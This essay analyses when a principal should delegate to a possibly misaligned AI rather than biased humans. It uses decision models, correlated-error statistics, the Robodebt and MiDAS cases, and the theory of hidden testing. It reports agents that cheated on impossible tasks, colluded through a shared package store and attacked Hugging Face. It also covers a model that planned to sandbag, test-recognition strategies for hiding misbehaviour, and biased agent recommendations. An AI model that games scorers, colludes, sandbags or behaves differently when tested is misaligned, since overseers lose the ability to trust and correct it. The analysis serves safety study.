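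In their example, a risky treatment works for 40 percent of patients, but the designer doesn't know which ones. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody, because treating everybody would be worth an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient.

The designer now asks the AI how a characteristic that 40 percent of patients have relates to the treatment's success. In the best case, the patients with the characteristic are exactly those who benefit, and the AI reports this. The designer treats them and gets 0.4.

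In the worst case, the characteristic is just as informative, but the AI reports that nobody who has it benefits, while two thirds of the other patients do. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report is consistent with what the designer already knows, and checking it against past data would not reveal the lie. The designer treats the 60 percent without the characteristic, none of whom benefit, and gets −0.6.

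If the designer puts a weight w on the worst case and 1 − w on the best, the AI is worth

0.4(1 − w) − 0.6w = 0.4 − w.

Using the AI is better than treating nobody if w is below 0.4. Fudenberg and Liang's model has no human expert, but one is easy to add. Suppose a doctor earns a fee for each treatment and therefore treats too many people. Out of every 100 patients, he treats 35 of the 40 who would benefit and 25 of the 60 who wouldn't, so his value is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.1. Fully trusting the AI is then better than relying on the doctor only if w is below 0.3.

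Fudenberg and Liang suggest that w can represent the probability that the AI is misaligned, but their best case also assumes that the characteristic perfectly identifies the right patients. If the characteristic is unrelated to the treatment, an aligned AI adds nothing, while a misaligned one can still make the same false report and get 60 percent of patients treated, for an average payoff of −0.12. The biased doctor is then the better choice whatever the value of w.

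### Trust, distrust and hedging

Fudenberg and Liang use "trust point" for the policy that gives the AI the 40 percent characteristic and "distrust point" for the policy that gives it nothing. They also find a hedge point, where the designer reveals a characteristic that separates just under 20 percent of patients from the rest.

To get the larger group treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of that group benefits. The group contains just over 80 percent of all patients, so the claim would imply that more than 40 percent of all patients benefit, which the designer knows is false. The AI can therefore influence only the treatment of the smaller group. The best case is about 0.2 and the worst is about −0.2.

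| What the designer reveals | Best case | Worst case | Value at weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40 percent group (trust) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 − w |
| Just under 20 percent (hedge) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4w |
| Nothing (distrust) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, biased doctor decides | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without the doctor, trust is best when w is below 1/3, hedging is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and distrust is best above 1/2. With the doctor, hedging is never best, because it overtakes trust only when w reaches 1/3, where hedging is worth about 0.07 and the doctor is already worth more. If the doctor were worth less than 0.07, hedging would be best for some values of w.

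If the AI can distinguish only a small group of patients, the designer is better protected when the treatment helps few patients. If the treatment works for 25 percent of patients and the AI can tell only 1 percent apart from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1 percent, because the designer would not believe that most of the rest benefit. If the treatment works for half of all patients, the AI could plausibly claim that either group should have it, so the group's small size gives no such protection. In both cases, records that the AI can't alter set the limit, and a designer without good records would be much more exposed.

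The designer can also choose a characteristic with limited power to predict who benefits. Suppose the treatment works for 30 percent of patients and w is 0.5. In the basic model, the AI is worth nothing on average. Fudenberg and Liang show that the designer should instead choose a characteristic that can prove that a patient needs treatment but can't prove that a patient doesn't. At least 16 percent of the patients in any group would then benefit, and the AI could influence the treatment of about 16 percent of all patients. The AI is worth about 0.16 at best and about −0.11 at worst. The possible loss is smaller than the possible gain because even a badly chosen group contains some patients who benefit. The average is a small gain of about 0.03, which depends on the designer knowing how predictive the characteristic could be.

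Fudenberg and Liang consider only an AI that is fully aligned or fully misaligned, and a designer who decides once. A system with an incomplete objective would not usually choose the most harmful lie that fits the data, so the worst case is probably too pessimistic for the hiring system that selects people who will stay. But the owner couldn't count on noticing its errors, since a report that agrees with everything she knows can still be wrong about each applicant.

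### Accuracy, alignment and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares agents on accuracy (how good their beliefs are), alignment (how closely their values match the principal's) and reach (the range of options and situations open to them). The principal may be uncertain about all three.

In one example from the paper, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she decides herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. She can also delegate the decision to Bob, who first learns one of the two values that are not in the box. If Bob shared her values, he would open the box only when the remaining two values had a positive average, and she would get about 2.33. But Bob values an opened box either 4 more than she does or 3 less, with equal probability. In the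 first case, he opens the box even when she would expect to lose by it, and in the second, he sometimes leaves it closed when she would expect to gain. Her average from delegating falls to about 1.92, slightly less than she gets by deciding herself, even though Bob knows more.

An agent must meet a much higher standard to be given every possible decision than to be useful in one. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that a principal should be willing to delegate every decision only if she would agree with all the agent's preferences once she knew its beliefs and values. They show that if she and the agent would still rank some pair of options differently, someone could construct a decision in which only those two were available and the difference mattered. She would lose by delegating that decision, so she should not delegate all of them.

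This is a high standard, and the biased manager wouldn't meet it either. The owner benefits from letting him choose the number of temporary workers because that decision gives him little room to act on his bias, but she would be unwise to let him set his own salary. According to Herrmann and colleagues, delegating one kind of decision can be worthwhile despite considerable misalignment if the agent is accurate enough or has better options. They assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which they acknowledge is rarely true of people or AI systems.

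Another example shows how a wider range of actions can make an agent worth delegating to. Alice may face any of three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the third closed, so she averages about 0.67 across the three. Bob has the same beliefs and values but may also face two better boxes, with averages of 2.5 and 5. He averages 1.9 across his five boxes, so Alice would benefit from delegating to him even if he charged her a fee of 1.

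Herrmann and colleagues point out that reach can also make things much worse. To extend their example, suppose Bob may also face a sixth box that loses Alice 20, and he opens it because he receives a commission. If the six boxes are equally likely, her average falls to −1.75. She would then do better with her original three boxes, although Bob still serves her perfectly in five cases out of six.

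The owner of the hiring firm faces the same trade-off when she decides whether to give the AI system access to the bank account. Suppose access lets an aligned system sign good workers before a competitor does, which is worth 0.1 to her each month, more than her whole loss from deciding alone. The system's threshold against the capped manager then rises from 0.5 percent to about 2 percent. At p = 0.02, her expected loss from hiring the wrong number of people is still about 0.127 if the system can hire 300. If the bank could limit the system's spending to the cost of 88 workers, the best cap at that p, this loss would fall to about 0.005, and she would keep most of the account's benefit.

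## One flaw repeated across many decisions

In the temporary-worker example, the AI system made one decision a month. Organisations also use a single system for thousands or millions of decisions, each too small to do much damage on its own. A flaw in the system can cause the same mistake in every case that triggers it. People make mistakes too, but a large group of people is less likely to all make the same one.

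A large number of decisions is not in itself a reason to prefer human agents. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 officials who each decide 2,000 cases a year and get 5 percent of them wrong, for a total of 100,000 wrong decisions. A system that gets 1 percent of the same two million cases wrong makes 20,000. If every wrong decision costs the agency $500, the officials' mistakes cost $50 million and the system's cost $10 million, even if all 20,000 have the same cause. The common cause matters only if mistakes that happen together cost more than the same number spread out, or are easier or harder to find and correct.

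### How far mistakes cancel out

A correlated error is an error that many decisions share because they come from the same model or rule. Suppose each of n decisions has an error with variance s², a measure of how widely the errors spread, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the average error is

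s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks as n grows, because unrelated mistakes partly cancel out. The first term stays the same however many decisions there are.

Suppose the hiring firm has grown to 1,000 branches and each hires one person a year. Whoever decides typically misjudges a new worker's value by $5,000 (one standard deviation, s), too high as often as too low. If the correlation ρ between any two branches' errors is 0.01, the variance of the average error is about 0.011s², and the firm's total error is typically about $524,000. If ρ is 1, the variance is s² and the total error is typically $5 million.

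The expected error is zero in both cases, so an owner who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either. But suppose a $3 million loss would bankrupt her. If the errors follow a bell curve, she has about a 27 percent chance of bankruptcy when ρ is 1 and practically none when ρ is 0.01.

### When every copy fails at once

Suppose human managers fail in 10 percent of decisions, independently of one another, while copies of one AI system all fail together with probability 2 percent and otherwise make no mistakes. If c is the direct loss when every decision fails, the expected loss is 0.1c with the humans and 0.02c with the AI.

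A total failure may also cost an extra amount R because the principal can't recover from it. For the owner, R might be the value of the business she would lose. A thousand independent managers will practically never all fail in the same year, so R affects only the AI's expected loss. The humans are better when

0.02(c + R) > 0.1c, which means R > 4c.

If c is $1 million, the owner should keep her managers when a total failure would cost her more than $4 million on top of the direct loss. A more reliable AI raises this threshold. If all the copies failed together with probability 0.1 percent, this additional loss would have to exceed $99 million.

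Human managers aren't fully independent either, since they may all follow the same bad manual. If they all fail together with probability q, and their overall failure rate is still 10 percent, the AI is worse when R > 0.08c/(0.02 − q). At q = 0.01, R has to exceed 8c. If q is 0.02 or more, the AI is better however large R is.

### A better algorithm that everyone uses

Shared errors can also hurt a principal when nothing unusual happens. In an "algorithmic monoculture", many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

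An invented example shows how both firms can lose. One applicant is outstanding and two are ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding applicant first 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. Otherwise she is equally likely to come second or third.

| Who ranks the applicants | Chance that Firm 1 hires her | Chance that Firm 2 hires her | Chance that either does |
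|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use people | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Only Firm 1 uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Both then end up worse off than when they used people. If the shared ranking puts an outstanding applicant last, both firms miss her, whereas with separate rankings the second firm could still notice her after the first had missed her.

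Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must still be worth more on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. The proof shows only that some algorithm more accurate than the humans has this effect. In the example, the loss disappears once the algorithm ranks the outstanding applicant first more than 76 percent of the time.

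The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the total loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves the question open for other models.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using AI systems from several companies may not prevent correlated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

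Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for a group of five weaker models. By the paper's measure, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

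The weaker models still failed together more often, because each was wrong much more often. If two models are each wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). This is about 5 percent for a pair of the stronger models and 16 percent for a pair of the weaker ones. A high correlation makes checking one model against another less useful, but it is a poor reason to prefer a worse model.

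By the same formula, a second supplier might do little to prevent ruin. Suppose the owner gives half her decisions to each of two systems, each of which fails completely with probability 2 percent, and only the failure of both would ruin her. If the failures were independent, both systems would fail with probability 0.04 percent, and R would have to exceed 200c for the human managers to be better. At a correlation of 0.56, the probability rises to about 1.1 percent and the threshold falls to 7c. This is a rough guide, because Hossain and colleagues measured errors on test questions, and disasters may be more or less correlated than those errors.

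Majority voting has a similar weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

The amount of overlap depends on the models and the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, but an average correlation of 0.90 among another group of models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found a possible way to choose less similar models. They measured how much two models' written answers had in common by compressing them together as computer files. After correction for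 chance, the least similar pairs shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs.

People also share errors when they judge the same question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the hiring managers' errors had a correlation of 0.2, rather than the 0.01 in the earlier example, the firm's total error would typically be about $2.2 million instead of $524,000. The earlier example is therefore favourable to people, at least where they rely on the same information.

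Most of these studies compare different models on the same question. The ruin calculation depends on whether one model fails in many cases at once, and there is less evidence about that. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable pattern of shared errors across questions in answers sampled independently from a single model. A pattern appeared when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Copies of a model therefore don't automatically fail together, and ρ = 1 is an extreme case. But this result doesn't rule out a blind spot that is present in every run, because it would not show up as a difference between runs.

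*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real hiring. It studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one company, pymetrics, to screen applicants. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The results of an earlier experiment with fictitious applicants to 108 large American firms did fit independent decisions. But those applicants were deliberately similar, while some real applicants may be weak candidates for most jobs, so the difference between the two results probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor.

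### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a known weakness. Hundreds of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the attack happened.

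OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and many of those agents looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task.

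Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that proved success. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, many on the board mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents therefore put enormous effort into getting round a check that probably didn't exist.

The incident involved coordination as well as a shared flaw, so it doesn't provide an estimate of ρ. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. The 700 agents were a small share of those OpenAI had launched, and they weren't all copies of one model. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary of the investigation that most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model and roughly 5 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one agent refused to take part and, according to the *Brief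 independent investigation*, described the other agent's actions as malicious.

Even so, a dishonest employee often needs accomplices, which gives employers some protection, and the incident suggests that this protection is weaker with AI agents. An AI agent whose training makes it likely to cheat on an impossible task may work alongside others with the same tendency. METR found that the agents together did things that none could have done alone.

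### Robodebt

Two governments have each applied one faulty rule to a whole population, with costly results. Australia's scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, popularly known as Robodebt, began in 2015. According to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*, the scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the scheme issued a debt notice without human oversight.

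According to The Independent, the scheme used average income to calculate what people should have received each fortnight, which produced false debts for those with irregular hours. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then claimed benefits in the second half and correctly reported no income. Her average over 26 fortnights is A$1,000, so the scheme would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

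The Robodebt scheme raised about 794,000 debts, worth A$1.76 billion, against around 526,000 people, according to the broadcaster SBS. By the end of 2016 it was under heavy public criticism, but the government continued to raise debts solely from average income until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging. The commission found that the scheme was inaccurate and did not follow the law on calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

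RNZ (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. Most of this was the A$1.76 billion in cancelled or refunded debts, which the government mostly had no right to collect, so its loss compared with never having run the scheme is smaller. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists about A$112 million in payments to victims in 2022 and a further A$475 million that the Federal Court approved in June 2026. Adding A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration brings the total to up to about A$660 million, excluding the cost of running the scheme. The victims suffered much more than a financial loss, and the royal commission linked the scheme to several suicides.

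### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions, and that it had automatically imposed large fines. Michigan Public's *Judge poised to approve Michigan unemployment glitch settlement* (2023) reports that the state seized tax refunds and took money from people's wages.

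MiDAS had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by the time its automatic decisions stopped in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the state's first review found that 93 percent of the cases it examined were wrong. The agency had also used MiDAS to search six years of claims that predated the system. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that MiDAS cost $47 million and that the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings.

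The state later paid $20 million to settle a class action, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, a small fraction of the people affected. The state had to refund others separately.

Both systems followed fixed rules and neither learned an objective from data nor looked for new ways to achieve it, so they are poor evidence about how often an AI agent will be misaligned. Officials told to average people's income would have made the same mistakes as Robodebt, though more slowly and with more chances for one of them to object. A modern AI agent might detect that a student had worked only half the year, or it might handle similar cases inconsistently.

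The two cases are better evidence of what happens after an organisation installs a faulty decision-maker and removes the people who would have looked at each file. Neither government came close to ruin, so R was small compared with their budgets. The schemes failed mainly because their error rates were so high. The common cause still made Robodebt more expensive, because one legal fault undermined every debt based on averaging, including any that people really owed.

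### Finding and correcting a shared flaw

The strongest reply to worries about correlated errors is that shared flaws are easier to find and repair. Suppose an AI system has a flaw that affects 1 percent of its decisions, and an auditor can recognise a wrong decision. A random sample of 300 decisions has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected decision. If 1,000 officials each have a different flaw that affects 1 percent of their decisions, the auditor needs to sample about 300 decisions from each official, or 300,000 in all, to have the same chance of finding each flaw.

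The flaw is also easier to repair in an AI system. A single change to the system can correct all future decisions, while the agency would have to retrain its officials one by one. The agency can also rerun old cases to find out whom the flaw affected. Bommasani and colleagues showed how useful this is when they had pymetrics evaluate 939 past applicants with 495 of its models, a test that would be infeasible with human interviewers. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so no one was rejected by all of them.

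An auditor can miss racial differences by combining results across positions. Earlier research by pymetrics combined the results for all positions and found no racial differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under American employment guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately and found differences that large for Black applicants in about 11 percent of positions.

The damage from a repeated error depends on the detection lag, which is the time before anyone discovers the problem, and on how long it then takes someone to act on the evidence. MiDAS ran for almost two years, even though an error rate of 93 percent should have been obvious from a handful of files. The Australian government continued with Robodebt for about three years after public criticism became intense.

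The ruin calculation can include the chance of a timely correction. If the owner has a probability d of stopping a total failure before it ruins her, the humans are better only when

R > 4c/(1 − d).

At d = 0.9 the threshold rises from 4c to 40c. This estimate is cautious, because stopping the failure early would also reduce the direct loss. Easier correction therefore outweighs the correlation between the mistakes when they happen one after another, the principal can reverse them or afford to pay for them, and she finds the flaw before the total becomes too large. Benefit payments usually meet these conditions if somebody reviews them.

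Correction helps much less when many copies act at the same time or the harm is irreversible. Greenblatt reports that in the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents were within hours using one agent's method of obtaining data. OpenAI could correct the model afterwards, but that would not undo the break-in.

The owner can partly control this by limiting how many decisions the system makes before anyone checks the results. If it sends all 1,000 job offers on one day, a flaw can affect every branch before she sees any of the new workers. If it sends 20 a week and she can recognise and stop a serious problem within four weeks, the flaw affects at most 80 hires. With c at $1 million, her direct loss is no more than $80,000. Hiring this way is slower, and it protects her only against flaws that become visible within those four weeks.

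## How long misalignment goes undetected

Many faults take the owner much longer than four weeks to find. If an agent costs her h a month, she discovers the fault after T months, and putting it right costs F, her accumulated loss is

hT + F.

Suppose the manager's favouritism costs the owner $3,000 a month, a colleague reports it after eight months, and replacing him costs $10,000. The owner loses $34,000. If an AI system's fault instead costs her $1,000 a month, goes unnoticed for 40 months, and costs $5,000 to correct, she loses $45,000. The AI does a third of the manager's harm each month, but she loses more with it because its fault goes undetected for longer than 29 months, the point at which the two losses would be equal.

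This comparison assumes that the human manager's favouritism ends when the owner discovers it. If every new manager soon had favourites of his own, she would go through five managers in the same 40 months and lose $170,000. The AI's lower monthly harm would then matter much more than how much longer its misalignment goes undetected.

Small faults also tend to last longer because they are harder to see. Suppose the owner judges an agent only by results, which vary by about $5,000 a month (one standard deviation, s) for reasons unrelated to the agent. She acts when the average shortfall is twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. A true shortfall of δ a month then takes about

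T = 4s²/δ²

months to stand out. A $3,000 shortfall takes 11 months and costs about $33,000 by then, while a $1,000 shortfall takes 100 months and costs $100,000. Dividing the monthly harm by three multiplies the lag by nine, so the total loss triples. An owner who watches only results can therefore lose more from the milder fault, and she needs some other way to inspect the agent.

### What the owner can inspect

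Much of the evidence about a manager reaches the owner without effort. His colleagues see whom he interviews, his friendships suggest which way he will lean, and he builds a record over several years. Tips exposed more cases in the fraud examiners' survey than any other method.

Nobody works beside a hiring system the way colleagues work beside a human recruiter, and its record may stop being a good guide to its behaviour when the vendor replaces the model. The owner therefore has to look for misalignment herself. She can read the logs of what the system did, run it repeatedly on the same cases, read any reasoning it writes out, or pay a specialist to analyse its internal workings.

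None of these shows the principal everything. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists three obstacles. An agent acts on material that its principal may never have read. The principal can read a model's parameters, but it is hard to work out what computation they perform. And an agent typically produces its explanation of a decision afterwards. Complete logs would largely remove the first obstacle if somebody had time to read them.

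Internal analysis might avoid the third problem, since it doesn't depend on what the system writes. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) think internal analysis may be harder to mislead than a standard benchmark, but they warn that an advanced system, or the training process that shapes it, could make this evidence less informative too.

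### The same case with one fact changed

The AI system's clearest advantage over the manager is that the owner can test it repeatedly. She can take 500 old applications, change only the address on each, and count how many decisions change. In an afternoon, that would expose a rule against long commutes. She can't do this with the manager, who would soon notice that he was reading the same applications again. If the check cut the time it takes to detect the AI's misalignment from 40 months to one, her loss in the first example would fall from $45,000 to $6,000, far below what the manager costs her.

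In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) used this method to find a bias in personal AI agents, which shop or make bookings for a user and can often read the user's emails. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, one for each combination of five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had two values, such as wealthy or financially troubled.

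The next experiment consisted of about 325,000 trials on 13 models. In each trial, the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. The requests, such as one mentioning a meeting in Chicago, contained no information about the user's wealth. Prices were the same for everyone, so an agent could make a user pay more only by recommending different options.

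Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The table shows the difference between the average prices recommended to wealthy and low-income users for three of the models.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, when the user asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
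| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

The first two columns don't prove that anyone was worse off, because wealthy people may prefer a more comfortable flight. The last column is better evidence of misalignment, because those users had asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy users and $128 to the low-income users. Each average covers five flights, so even a faithful list would have averaged more than $91, the price of the cheapest ticket, but it would have been the same for both groups. Giving the agent a maximum price nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

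A user couldn't discover this bias from her own results. She would see five plausible flights, but not what the agent had recommended to other people, and the agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. She could repeat the request with her profile and emails disconnected, but she would probably do so only if she already suspected that they mattered. A company that runs the agent for many users could compare their recommendations much more easily.

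Changing one fact at a time also helped to find the cause. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked access to users' financial information, flight gaps of $74 to $198 fell to roughly $10 to $20. But blocking employment information increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, so a company that had guessed at the cause and hidden users' jobs could have made the problem worse.

These gaps may be larger or smaller in real use, because the invented users were either clearly rich or clearly poor and each trial was a single request rather than a long conversation. Some models also made up options that weren't on the list, so Priyanshu and colleagues left out 5 of the 39 combinations of model and product.

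### Hiding which tasks are tests

Rerunning old cases shows the owner how a system will treat real applicants only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what a principal can learn by hiding from the system whether a task is real.

In their model, the AI system is either aligned or misaligned, and it takes either a good or a bad action in each task. In real use, the principal gets G from a good action and −1 from a bad one. An aligned system gets the same payoffs, while a misaligned system gets R from a bad action and −1 from a good one. All payoffs are zero in tests and when the principal decides not to use the system. She runs N tests and, in the simplest version, uses the system only if it takes the good action in every test.

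A misaligned system that can recognise the tests passes them all and then does harm. But suppose it can't tell tests from real tasks and remembers nothing from one task to the next, which economists call imperfect recall. It then has to use the same probability of a good action, γ, throughout. Its expected payoff is

γ^N × [R(1 − γ) − γ].

The first part is the chance of passing every test, and the part in brackets is the average payoff in real use. The best choice for the misaligned system is

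γ = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)].

If R is 1 and there is one test, γ and the chance of passing are both 0.25. With five tests, γ rises to about 0.42, but the chance of passing all five falls to about 0.013. As the number of tests grows, a misaligned system behaves better but becomes less likely to pass them all.

Hidden tests can change which agent the owner should choose. Suppose G is 0.5, the system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and the manager's choices are worth 0.3 to the owner. Using the system untested is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25, so she should keep the manager. If she runs five hidden tests and keeps him only when the system fails, she can expect about 0.40. If the system can recognise the tests, passing them is no evidence that it is aligned, and she should keep the manager.

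Tests can also make a misaligned system useful. If R is 9, the system gains enough from being used that it is willing to take the good action up to 90 percent of the time. The owner can announce that she will accept any system that produces good results at least some share of the time, with that share set just below 90 percent. With enough tests, a misaligned system passes by behaving well almost 90 percent of the time, and it behaves equally well in real use because it can't tell real use from a test. Its choices are then worth about 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 to her, slightly more than the manager's.

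This second benefit depends on the principal keeping her word. If she would use such a system regardless of its results, it has no incentive to behave well. Chen and colleagues show that a principal who can't commit in advance can still use the tests to screen out misaligned systems, but she can't benefit from using one.

In theory, testing works just as well on a system that remembers earlier tasks but doesn't know how many tests there will be, provided that the principal commits to a random number of tests and a rule for using the system. Without that commitment the tests are useless, because a misaligned system will misbehave at the last possible stage, when it knows that the task must be real. A principal who expects this won't use a system that she had reason to distrust at the start.

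### What the tests have to be like

The result depends on the demanding assumptions that the principal can simulate the real task convincingly, recognise every bad action, and keep the tests from having real consequences. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that a system that could tell the tests from the real task might hide its intentions until it was in use.

Hiring meets some of these conditions better than others. The owner can supply realistic applications, but she often can't say which applicant would have been best, so a harmful choice may look like reasonable judgement. Aligned systems also make mistakes in practice. If one errs in 1 percent of tests, a rule that rejects a system for any error has a 63 percent chance of rejecting it within 100 tests.

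Kovařík and colleagues show that a clean record depends heavily on what the system knows. They imagine a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. If a misaligned assistant inserted a security flaw in 1 percent of tasks whatever the circumstances, it would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing every test.

A strategic assistant would insert flaws less often. If it can't recognise the tests and loses nothing by writing safe code, its best rate is about one flaw in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing every test, after which it inserts about ten flaws in the 10,000 real tasks. Running 10,000 tests would leave its chance of passing at about 37 percent but reduce the expected number of flaws to about one. That is a large improvement if each flaw does a little damage, but not if a single flaw could ruin the firm.

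A system may also notice clues about whether it is being tested. If it recognises most tests but not all, the principal can still catch it with the rest. The greater danger is a clue that appears in real tasks but never in tests. A misaligned system could then behave well until it saw that clue, and extra tests would make no difference. Chen and colleagues prove that a principal can still screen out misaligned systems with enough tests if every clue that might appear in real use also appears regularly in testing. The principal should therefore consider how closely her tests match real use before deciding how many to run.

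Fudenberg and Liang say their limits on what an AI is told complement this kind of testing, because the limits reduce the harm without identifying which systems are misaligned.

### Models that recognise tests

Systems behaved differently under test long before language models existed. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. That deception was deliberate, but Kovařík and colleagues also describe an experiment with simulated organisms in which nobody intended to deceive. Researchers who wanted to prevent the organisms from reproducing quickly checked the rate at particular times, and the organisms evolved to reproduce quickly at all other times. An AI system could similarly learn in training to behave differently when tested, without any plan to mislead its owner.

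There is now good evidence that language models can often recognise tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports this ability in frontier models and provides a tool that measures how reliably a model recognises evaluations and how easy each evaluation is to recognise. The second measurement is particularly useful to testers, who could use it to find and improve tests that are easy to recognise.

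A model that recognises a test won't necessarily misbehave outside it. In an early example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 had information that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It first planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this was probably a test of ethics, and answered correctly. The correct answers are weak evidence of what it would have done if it had believed the situation was real. GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations are likewise weak evidence of what it would do in a situation it believed was real.

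This evidence undermines Chen and colleagues' central assumption, at least for tests that a model can easily identify. It doesn't show how often a particular hiring system would recognise the owner's tests, which could be ordinary applications that she mixes in with real ones.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can monitor this reasoning for signs of trouble. If a problem appears there before it appears in the results, monitoring could shorten the detection lag considerably. A 2025 paper co-written by Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers described this method as valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports.

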